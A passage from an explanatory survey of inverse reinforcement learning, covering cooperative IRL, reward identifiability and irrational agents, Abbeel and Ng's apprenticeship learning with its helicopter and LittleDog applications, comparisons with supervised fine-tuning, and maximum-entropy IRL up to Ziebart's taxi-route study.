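Sixteen years later, Russell and three Berkeley colleagues, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Abbeel, turned IRL into a formal statement of the alignment problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) began with two faults in the obvious plan of having a robot infer a person's reward and adopt it. First, a robot that learns that someone wants coffee should want that person to have coffee, rather than want coffee itself. Second, IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare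 beans are or what to do if the pot is left on the heat.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a two-player game between a human and a robot. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions, a discount factor, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The parameter θ (theta) represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. Because both players receive the same reward, the robot gains by learning what the human wants and the human gains by teaching it, so designers do not need to program in either motive separately.

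In one example from the paper, a person wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that the person prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1 in total, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

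So expert behaviour is not always the best teaching, even for a robot that expects expert behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a grid where a simulated person steers the robot for the first half of the time, after which the robot acts alone. To choose a demonstration τ, they maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward earned during the demonstration. The second penalises any difference between the demonstration's features and those the robot would expect from someone with the true θ, and η (eta) sets the balance between the two terms. In the paper's illustration, the expert heads straight for the best spot and stays there, while the teacher visits both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, with 3 or 10 features, robots that learned from the teacher did significantly better than those that learned from the expert. The "person" was an algorithm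 that knew how the robot learned, so the result does not show that real people teach this way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker cannot see the whole state. The hidden part is θ, so the number of states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. The best joint behaviour depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ. Solving the POMDP is exponentially easier than solving the general problem of two players with private information, but it is still difficult because the decision-maker has to choose a complete rule for the human, with an action for each value of θ. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are already 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules.

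Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by exploiting the human player's full information. Their method also works with some models of imperfect people. But the solutions in both papers assume that the two players have agreed on a scheme in advance, and a designer can program only the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that such agreement is "clearly infeasible" with real people and left the coordination problem for later work.

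Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) descends from the 2000 paper, with which it shares an author and a definition. It did not depend on deep learning, since its experiments would have run on a computer from 2000. CIRL added the concept of the human as a teacher, so it is hard to describe as the implementation of an idea that was already complete.

### Goals and irrationality

AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the most ambitious form of IRL as learning human preferences from raw observations of human behaviour. This is difficult because people make mistakes, so someone who loses at chess did not necessarily want to lose.

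Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things, a reward R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns goals into behaviour, including every bias and blind spot. We observe only the result, the policy p(R), and have to work out both parts. Any reward at all can fit, given a suitable planner. In the two-state world, the expert who moves to B and stays might be

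- a rational person with reward (0, 1),
- a perfectly self-defeating person with reward (1, 0), who always does the worst possible thing, or
- a creature of habit who would go to B whatever the rewards were.

More data will not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that we know the person's entire policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simpler explanation, but that does little to rule out the second and third explanations, contrived as they look. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Given the program for the simplest pair that fits, a few extra lines of code can apply its planner to its reward and so produce the policy. A few more can turn the policy into the creature of habit, whose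 planner is "follow this policy" and whose reward is zero. The program for this empty explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest one. A few lines can also change the sign of the reward and have the planner change it back, so the self-defeating person is about as simple as the rational one.

They also conjectured, with informal arguments, that the true explanation is much more complicated than the empty ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The case against simplicity holds even without this conjecture, because a rule that cannot tell a goal from its opposite is already useless for learning what people want. Choosing a programming language in which the right answer is short avoids the result, but that choice builds in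 the assumption that was missing from the data.

IRL can also infer the wrong goal when its model of the person is wrong in more ordinary ways. In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans consider Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last one. They ran IRL on her behaviour with a model that allowed for random mistakes but not for procrastination. After six days, the model assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. A model that also allowed for procrastination never did. They give similar examples in which the model is wrong about what people know. If a model assumes that people know a café's opening hours, it may infer that someone who walks to a café that has already closed likes walking.

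A model can predict behaviour accurately and still make these errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time. One with the right goal but a few wrong details could easily score lower, in which case training would favour the wrong goal.

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. They call these "normative assumptions" and do not think the problem is hopeless, because a designer could try to build them in. The procrastination example supports this view, since one correct assumption about human weakness was enough to avoid a confident error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*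 (2022) lists other attempts to deal with the problem, some of which add biases to the model by hand and some of which try to learn the planner from data.

Another reply is to examine the calculation behind a person's action. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet, either because she wants the money and has calculated that her cards are good, or because she wants her opponent to win and has judged from his manner that he will. The two calculations differ, so an observer who could read them would know which goal she had. But the observer would need to know what the parts of the calculation represent, which is hard for a program and much harder for a brain.

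CIRL also offers an answer, because a person who can teach gives the robot better evidence than one who merely acts. But teaching is also behaviour, so the robot still has to assume that the person is trying to inform it and is reasonably good at doing so.

### What the data can identify

Researchers have since worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains once we make an assumption about the planner. The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational: they choose better actions more often, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. For such an agent, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits a known policy π. Without its time indices, the formula is

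R(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)],

where ν (nu) can be any function of the state. The last two terms are the potential-based shaping of the previous section, with −ν as the potential. So the behaviour fixes the reward up to shaping and no further.

Noise in an agent's choices can reveal more about its reward. In the two-state world, with the standard amount of noise, an agent with reward (0, 1) chooses B about 71% of the time, one with (5, 5) half the time, and one with (0, 100) practically always. An observer can therefore distinguish three rewards that a perfect expert's behaviour would not separate. But (0, 1) and (5, 6) still produce identical behaviour. The extra information comes entirely from the assumption about mistakes, so an observer who does not know how noisy the agent is also cannot tell (0, 1) from (0, 100) with a hundred times the noise.

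Two papers from May 2026 confirm this in more general settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result from small tables to continuous states and actions, and proves that two rewards give the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping or in situations that the agent never enters. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* stresses that the ambiguity comes from the model, not from a defect in any algorithm. It traces the result partly to a 2002 econometrics paper, so economists had at least part of the answer long before most machine learning researchers were looking for it.

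Choosing one reward from the remaining set still requires a convention or a prior belief. The method in the 2025 paper favours rewards that are mostly zero or have some other simple structure, which is close to what Ng and Russell did with λ. The choice is harmless for a robot that works in the same world as the expert, because shaping does not change the best policy. It can matter if the transition probabilities change, because the formula averages over next states using the old ones.

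This kind of ambiguity shrinks with better data. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a 2016 result that observing optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments determines the reward, apart from its scale and an added constant. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) similarly proves that there are ideal environments for learning a reward. Putting a toll between A and B and watching what the expert does is a simple example of changing the environment to learn more about the reward.

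Joar Skalse is less optimistic about inverse reinforcement learning. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), he and Alessandro Abate describe exactly which rewards cannot be distinguished under several standard models of behaviour, and which errors in those models are tolerable. They conclude that, except perhaps in very narrow domains, nobody will realistically eliminate either the ambiguity or the modelling errors.

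### Which obstacles larger models remove

Some of the difficulties in 2000 were due to scale. Researchers had to choose features by hand and solve a full planning problem in every round. Neural networks and faster computers have largely dealt with both. The grid problem of 2000 had 25 parameters. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application, to route preferences in Google Maps, fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips.

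A larger model does not resolve reward ambiguity, because the theorems concern the information in the data and hold for a learner of any size. No model can tell (0, 1) from (5, 6) if both predict the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise expect their result to apply to IRL methods "no matter how powerful they become". Their pencil-and-paper work supports the ideas-first view, since it identified an obstacle for large models without anyone having to build one.

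Errors like the one about the boring task fall somewhere in between. Given a long enough record, a stronger model should infer from the person stopping on day 100 that the task was a means to an end. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that such records are common. Companies have short snapshots of many people, and their long records mostly cover online behaviour.

Large language models may help in a way the early work did not anticipate. Their training text is full of people explaining what others wanted and where they went wrong, so it contains many of the shared assumptions that a record of actions lacks. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the assumptions still come from outside the behaviour. But the training text doesn't settle which assumptions to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and others in which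 people described their own values differently when the order of the questions changed.

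## Learning a task from demonstrations: apprenticeship learning, 2004

Apprenticeship learning means learning to perform a task as well as someone who demonstrates it. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng showed how to do this with IRL, even though many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Their algorithm looks for a policy that would score about as well as the demonstrator under any reward the demonstrator might have, so it does not need to find the true one. Within four years, researchers had used this and related methods to make a model helicopter fly aerobatics and a four-legged robot cross rough ground.

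### Copying the driver directly

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is to ignore rewards. A program records what the expert did in each situation and learns to do the same in similar situations. Researchers call this direct imitation or behavioural cloning.

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each with the correct steering direction. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Training took half an hour, whereas other researchers at the university had spent many months programming and tuning traditional methods to drive about as well.

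A later version was trained in about five minutes on a person's driving, and reached the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. But a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network had no examples of what to do if a small mistake took the van to one side. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau shifted each camera image sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, up to seven steps in each direction, and corrected the steering direction to match. Each moment of driving then gave 15 training examples, 14 of them from positions where the van had never been.

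ALVINN was also not given a destination, so at a fork in the road the network could favour both branches and steer back and forth between them. A reward function would help, because the driver's goal still applies in situations the driver never met. Abbeel and Ng made a similar point about motorways, where repeating an expert's exact path is useless because the traffic is different every time.

### Feature expectations

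Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The expected return of a policy π is then a weighted sum too:

E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ] = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

The numbers in μ(π) are the policy's feature expectations. Each is the expected discounted total of one feature under the policy. With γ = 0.99, a car that always stays in the middle lane has a feature expectation of 100 for that lane.

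Suppose a learner finds a policy whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Whatever the true weights w\* are, the difference between the two returns is

|w\*·μ(π) − w\*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w\*‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second holds because the weight vector has length at most 1. The result is true for every permitted set of weights, so the learner doesn't need to know which set is right. This avoids the ambiguity that Ng and Russell faced in 2000, at least for a learner that acts in the same world as the expert.

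The guarantee weakens if the features leave out part of the reward. Suppose they omit a passenger's comfort, which adds or subtracts up to 0.05 per step. With γ = 0.99, the omission can change each return by up to 5 in either direction, so a learner that matches every feature exactly might still do 10 points worse than the expert.

### Closing the gap

The algorithm finds a matching policy with a loop similar to the one that Ng and Russell had used for samples of behaviour:

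1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, for which the expert outdoes every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. Stop if t is no larger than ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

Step 2, the IRL step, is mathematically the same as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here, one group contains the expert's feature expectations and the other contains those of all the learner's policies.

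Suppose a driver keeps switching between two lanes and spends 60% of the time in the left one. With γ = 0.9, the driver's feature expectations for the left and right lanes are (6, 4). The learner starts with a policy of always driving on the left, which has feature expectations (10, 0). The weights (−0.71, 0.71) give the driver the largest margin over this policy, 5.7. The best policy for those weights is always to drive on the right, which gives (0, 10). Whichever lane is worth more, one of the learner's two policies now does at least as well as the driver, so the margin is zero and the loop stops.

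The designer can then inspect the list and choose a policy, or mix several. Here the learner can pick a lane at the start of each journey, left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, and stay in it. The mixture has feature expectations of (6, 4), so it gets the same expected reward as the driver, whatever the reward for each lane. But it never changes lanes. If the driver enjoys changing lanes, the learner fails to capture that, because lane changes were not a feature. The reward that the algorithm guessed along the way was also wrong, since a driver who wanted only the right lane would never have left it.

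### Nineteen thousand demonstrations, or one

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always ends. With k features, the number of rounds is at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) ),

where O means that the formula omits a constant factor.

Their other theorem concerns the number of demonstrations. The learner has to estimate the expert's feature expectations from examples, and a small sample may be misleading. To come within ε of the expert's return with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

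m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The proof limits the chance that any one estimated feature expectation is far from its true value, then allows for k chances to be wrong. Neither formula contains the number of states, so a large world needs no more demonstrations than a small one with the same features.

The numbers can still be large. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99, returns are at most 100. If we accept an error of 10, then ε(1 − γ) is 0.1. With 15 features and 95% confidence, the formula gives 30/0.01 × log 600, or about 19,190 demonstrations, which would take 640 hours to record at two minutes each. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments also had 15 features, but they used a single two-minute demonstration of each style and stopped after 30 rounds. The formula for n, without its constant, gives about 7,500 rounds.

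The theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is enough in the worst case, however erratic the expert is and whatever the true weights are. A steady driver's habits are obvious after far fewer demonstrations. But the guarantee does not cover an experiment with one demonstration, so only the results can show that the method works with so little data.

Later algorithms improved on these figures. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) describes an earlier method by Syed and Schapire that needs a number of rounds proportional to log k instead of k log k. That method can also beat the expert if the designer knows which features are good. For example, if the expert scores 3 for safety and 2 for speed, a policy that scores 4 for both is better however much each feature matters, as long as neither has a negative weight. Syed and colleagues then replaced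 the loop with one linear program, which Abbeel and Ng had raised as a possibility in 2004. The linear program ran up to a hundred times faster in their experiments and produced a single policy instead of a mixture.

### A large grid and five ways to drive

Abbeel and Ng first tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions. Roughly a tenth of the regions carried a reward, and 30% of moves went in a random direction. They compared the algorithm with three other methods. One repeated the expert's action in any square the expert had visited in the demonstrations, and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region from the expert's actions there.

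The IRL algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the others needed. This was mostly because the direct imitator had to learn an action for each of 16,384 squares, while the IRL algorithm had only 64 features to learn about. The programs with one rule per region never matched the expert, whose behaviour was too complicated for such rules. But the test favoured IRL, because the algorithm knew the exact transition probabilities, which the imitators did not use, and the true reward was a weighted sum of its features.

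The driving simulator was a harder test. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The table gives the share of time the demonstrator and the learned policy each spent in collision, and the weight the algorithm gave to collisions.

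| Style | Demonstrator | Learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Keep right, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Drive beside the road, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Keep to the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

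The algorithm learned the aims of a driver who crashed on purpose as readily as those of a careful one, and the policy it learned from the crashing driver spent slightly more time in collision than that driver did. The method aligns a policy with whoever gives the demonstration and does nothing to protect other people on the road, so somebody has to decide whose behaviour is worth copying.

The last two drivers spent the same share of their time in collision, but one was trying to hit other cars and the other was ignoring them. The learned weights on collisions differ by a factor of more than ten, which suggests that IRL can sometimes distinguish what a person wants from the side effects of their behavior. The evidence is weak, because the theory gives no guarantees about the weights and there was only one demonstration of each style. There was also no true reward to score the policies against,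 and a person chose the final policy for each style by inspection.

### A helicopter and a four-legged robot

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, flew a model helicopter through four manoeuvres that no autonomous helicopter had completed before: a flip, a roll and two kinds of funnel. A funnel is a fast sideways circle with either the nose or the tail pointing at the centre. In one funnel, the helicopter flew twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots could match that accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

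The reward had 24 features, such as errors in position and abrupt changes to the controls. Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot and ran the 2004 algorithm, but the weights it produced were often unsafe to fly. The two-lane example suggests one reason, which is that the intermediate guesses can be extreme even when the final mixture is sensible. So they adjusted the weights by hand, changing those for the features where the helicopter's flight differed most from the pilot's. For the flip, they spent about an hour choosing weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which had not happened in the pilot's flips, so they raised the penalty for abrupt control changes.

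Kolter, Abbeel and Ng, in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, taught a small four-legged robot called LittleDog to cross rough terrain. Choosing every foothold for a whole crossing is difficult even for an expert. Instead, they drew one path for the robot's body across an easy practice terrain and corrected 20 poor footsteps, which took about ten minutes. Each correction says that the reward of the chosen foothold s′ should be higher than that of every other foothold s″ within reach:

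w·φ(s′) ≥ w·φ(s″) + 1 − ξ,

where ξ (xi) allows for mistakes in the advice. The demonstrated path similarly had to score higher than other paths. Both kinds of advice bear on the same weights, because the reward for a body position was the average reward of the footholds around it.

| What the robot learned from | Practice terrain | Harder test terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Path and footsteps | 31.0 seconds | 35.3 seconds |
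| Footsteps only | 33.5 seconds | 45.7 seconds |
| Path only | Fell | Fell |
| No learning | 40.3 seconds | Fell |

Kolter and colleagues had previously spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand. None of the hand-tuned versions was significantly better than the controller learned from ten minutes of advice, and many were much worse. Other institutions were working with the same robot, and the fastest crossing by any team in public evaluations took 39 seconds on terrain of similar difficulty, though Kolter and colleagues warn that a direct comparison is hard.

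About a year later, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, combined repeated demonstrations of a manoeuvre to estimate the flight the pilot intended. A pilot makes different mistakes each time, so they treated each demonstration as an imperfect copy of that flight, sometimes faster and sometimes slower. The helicopter then performed a complete airshow. It also flew the "tic-toc", in which it swings back and forth with its tail towards the ground like an upside-down pendulum. Attempts to write a path for this manoeuvre by hand had failed repeatedly, but the learned path worked on the first flight, and the helicopter flew the manoeuvre better than the pilot had.

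### What inverse reinforcement learning contributed

These robots needed a goal, a model of how they would respond to their controls, and a controller that could use both. In 2006, Abbeel and colleagues learned the helicopter's model from flight data, using only five minutes of flying for the flips and rolls. To improve a model, they flew the helicopter as well as the model allowed, added the new data, and repeated the process, which never took more than three rounds. Standard methods for exploring an unfamiliar system would have crashed the helicopter. The controller came from differential dynamic programming, which replaces a hard control problem with a series of easier ones that have known solutions. IRL contributed only a principle for adjusting the reward that people applied by hand.

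Inferring rewards contributed even less to the 2008 flights. Coates and colleagues inferred a path rather than a reward, and penalised the helicopter for departing from it. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, report that a fairly wide range of such rewards worked, probably because the path was already close to one the helicopter could fly. Predicting the helicopter's motion was more difficult. In violent manoeuvres, the acceleration their general model predicted could be wrong by up to three times that of gravity, so they used the demonstrations to fit a separate model for each moment of the flight. The flights are strong evidence for learning from demonstrations but provide little evidence about inferring rewards.

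LittleDog is a cleaner test of IRL because the robot used the same kinds of planner with and without learning. On the harder terrain, it fell without the learned weights and crossed in 35 seconds with them, so its success was due to the learned reward. This is the best evidence in the early work against the inertness view, because the method solved a real problem without deep learning, and weeks of expert effort had not produced a better solution.

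People had done much of the work in advance by designing the terrain features, splitting the problem into paths and footsteps, and installing a motion-capture system to track the robot. Supporters of the inertness view can point to this preparation, which does limit how far the method could spread to other tasks. But it does not make the method inert, because after similar preparation, Abbeel and colleagues could teach a helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour.

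### Telling a person from a program

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later compared the 2004 algorithm with his own proposal for training AI systems by imitation. In his proposal, an evaluator learns to distinguish a person's behaviour from an agent's, while the agent learns to pass as the person. Christiano found the two schemes almost identical apart from simplifying assumptions in the older one. The weights in step 2 of the 2004 algorithm are a simple test for telling the expert from the learner, and step 4 trains a policy to pass that test. Christiano made the comparison after setting out his proposal, so the 2004 paper may have helped to clarify his idea more than to inspire it.

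The comparison explains why the algorithm keeps its old policies. If the evaluator only had to distinguish the latest policy from the expert's, the learner in the two-lane example would alternate for ever between always left and always right, whereas keeping both policies ends the cycle.

It also exposes a weakness, which Christiano illustrates with an imagined video game where a human player sometimes collects a star that the agent cannot learn to reach. The evaluator learns that collecting a star is a sign of a human player, so the agent tries to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have matched the human's score some other way. Abbeel and Ng's proof avoids this case by assuming that the reinforcement learning step always finds the best policy. Christiano's remedy is for the person to look at what the evaluator has learned, then demonstrate the game again without collecting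 stars. Inspecting the evaluator is easy when it is a short list of weights but could be very hard when it is a large neural network.

Christiano also observes that an agent trained to match an expert copies every quirk the features can measure and cannot do better than the expert. Syed and colleagues' method is a partial exception because it adds knowledge about which features are good. Christiano thinks imitation need not be limited to human ability, since the people giving demonstrations could use AI. He is more concerned that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the same goal in another way.

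### Language models trained on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on examples of good answers, often before any training on human preferences. In the terms of an MDP, the state sₜ is the text so far and the action aₜ is the next word, or more exactly the next fragment of text. Training adjusts the model's policy π to minimise

−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

which means making each of the demonstrator's words as probable as possible.

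This is done for the same reason as apprenticeship learning: it is much easier to write a good answer than a formula for one. It also depends on the demonstrator in the same way, so a model that learns from misleading answers will give misleading answers, just as the simulated car learned to crash. But the method is the one ALVINN used, which does not infer a reward or search for a policy that scores well under one.

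Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the expert's feature totals over a whole course of behaviour, while fine-tuning matches one choice at a time. A model that matched every choice exactly would also match the totals, including those for features nobody had thought of. But small errors can add up. If a model had a 1% chance at each word of straying from the kind of text its demonstrators wrote, and never recovered, the chance that it was still on course after 100 words would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The van had the same problem when it drifted to the side of the road. A language model can often recover because it has usually read a great deal of other text first, but there is no equivalent of shifting the van's camera image and adjusting the steering to produce the right continuation of a bad sentence.

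One argument for inferring a reward in 2004 was that a few weights can summarise behaviour too complicated to copy directly. Large neural networks weakened that argument because they can represent very complicated policies. They also learn their own features, as ALVINN had done on a small scale. Deep learning made the older, simpler idea of direct imitation practical for language without using the 2004 algorithm. This fits the inertness view fairly well for direct imitation of language, but not for LittleDog.

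Transition probabilities, one of the 2004 algorithm's difficulties, would have been trivial for a language model writing a single answer, because the next state is the old text with a word added. But the algorithm would also have needed a list of features that could measure how good an answer is, and that list was missing. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need this list, but it doesn't produce a reward function either, so a designer has no separate measure of quality for choosing between two answers that no demonstrator wrote.

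## Allowing for imperfect demonstrators: maximum-entropy methods, 2008 to 2026

A reward function inferred from demonstrations could supply the measure of quality that supervised fine-tuning lacks, but real demonstrators make mistakes and contradict themselves. Maximum-entropy IRL, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2008, allows for this by assuming that people take better courses of action more often but don't always take the best one. The method predicted taxi drivers' routes several years before AlexNet, and in 2016 two groups combined it with neural networks.

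### One slip can erase a preference

In the two-state world used earlier, an expert who always moves from A to B shows that B's reward is at least as high as A's. Suppose she instead stays in A one time in twenty. If we assume that all her choices are optimal, staying must be optimal too, so A's reward must also be at least as high as B's. The two rewards must then be equal, so one slip cancels the evidence from the other nineteen choices.

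Max-margin planning (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than any alternative. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that often no such reward exists, either because the demonstrator behaved imperfectly or because the features leave out something the demonstrator cared about.

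Feature matching, the basis of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, doesn't need a perfect expert, but too many policies can match the expert's feature totals. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by driving in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges on one trip, and avoiding interstates and bridges on every other trip. If only those two features mattered, the model would earn the same reward as the driver, but it would be useless for predicting where the driver will go next.

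In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the requirement of perfect behaviour with a probability. They assumed that an expert with reward R chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp( α Q\*(s, a) ),

where Q\* is the optimal Q-value under R and α is the observer's confidence in the expert's ability. Bayes' rule then combines this with a prior, which is the observer's belief about the reward before seeing any behaviour. The result is a probability for every possible reward instead of a single answer.

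Suppose we watch ten choices in state A, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9, and see nine moves to B and one stay. If we thought the rewards (0, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 0) equally likely beforehand, then although the one stay weakens the evidence for (0, 1), it is now about 14 times as probable as (5, 5) and about 1,300 times as probable as (1, 0).

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000 is a special case of their Bayesian method. When the expert is perfect and the observer knows the whole policy, the algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours small rewards. Ng and Russell had presented λ as a heuristic, but this result lets it be interpreted as a belief about what rewards are like. In tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The imperfect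 experts in these tests were two programs, one that had stopped learning early and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

### From feature totals to probabilities

Ziebart and colleagues kept feature matching and added a rule for choosing among the many answers. Write ζ (zeta) for a path, f(ζ) for its feature totals, and f̃ for the average totals in the demonstrations. Of all the ways to assign probabilities to paths that give the averages f̃, they chose the one with the highest entropy,

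H = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ).

Entropy is highest when the probabilities are spread as evenly as the constraints allow, so some paths are more likely than others only as far as the feature totals require.

Calculus gives the form of the answer. Attach a multiplier θ to the feature totals and another, μ, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) is zero:

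−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + μ = 0, so P(ζ) = exp( θ·f(ζ) ) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers θ act as reward weights, and θ·f(ζ) is the total reward of the path. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, has the same exponential form.

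To find the weights, we make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Their average log-probability is θ·f̃ − log Z, and its gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ).

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature totals minus the totals the model predicts. If drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. When each action has only one possible outcome, any local maximum is also a global maximum. At the best weights the two totals are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the learner's return still applies.

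### Three routes home

Suppose a driver has three routes home, which take 10, 12 and 14 minutes, and time is the only feature. In ten trips the driver takes the first route six times, the second three times and the third once, for an average of 11 minutes.

| Route | Observed share | Weight 0 | Weight −0.2 | Weight −0.417 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60% | 33.3% | 47.2% | 61.6% |
| 12 minutes | 30% | 33.3% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
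| 14 minutes | 10% | 33.3% | 21.2% | 11.6% |
| Average time | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 11.0 |

With a weight of zero, the model's expected time is 12 minutes. The gradient is 11 − 12 = −1, so a step of size 0.2 changes the weight to −0.2. The expected time is now about 11.5 minutes, the gradient is about −0.5, and the weight keeps falling until it reaches −0.417 per minute, where the averages are equal.

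Feature matching alone would also allow a model that splits the trips equally between the first two routes and gives no probability to a route the driver took. If a method requires every trip to be optimal, the only explanation it allows is that the driver doesn't care about time.

Applying the formula to whole paths rather than single actions also avoids a bias. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which start along the same road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities to one action at a time, as Ramachandran and Amir's does, splits the trips equally at the first junction and again at the second, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25%. The driver then seems to prefer one route only because of where the roads fork.

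A city has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues worked backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentials for the roads that lead to it, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each road. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the exact calculation is generally intractable, so they had to assume that chance has little effect on behaviour.

The model also assumes that mistakes are random and that those losing a lot of reward are rare. A habitual mistake, such as Alice's procrastination in Steinhardt and Evans's example, still looks like a preference.

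### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on taxi drivers because drivers choose routes by preference as well as speed. Earlier research had found that only 35% of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a popular route planner. When Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose between seven routes for one familiar journey, no more than eight chose any one route under the same conditions, and four commercial mapping services gave three different routes.

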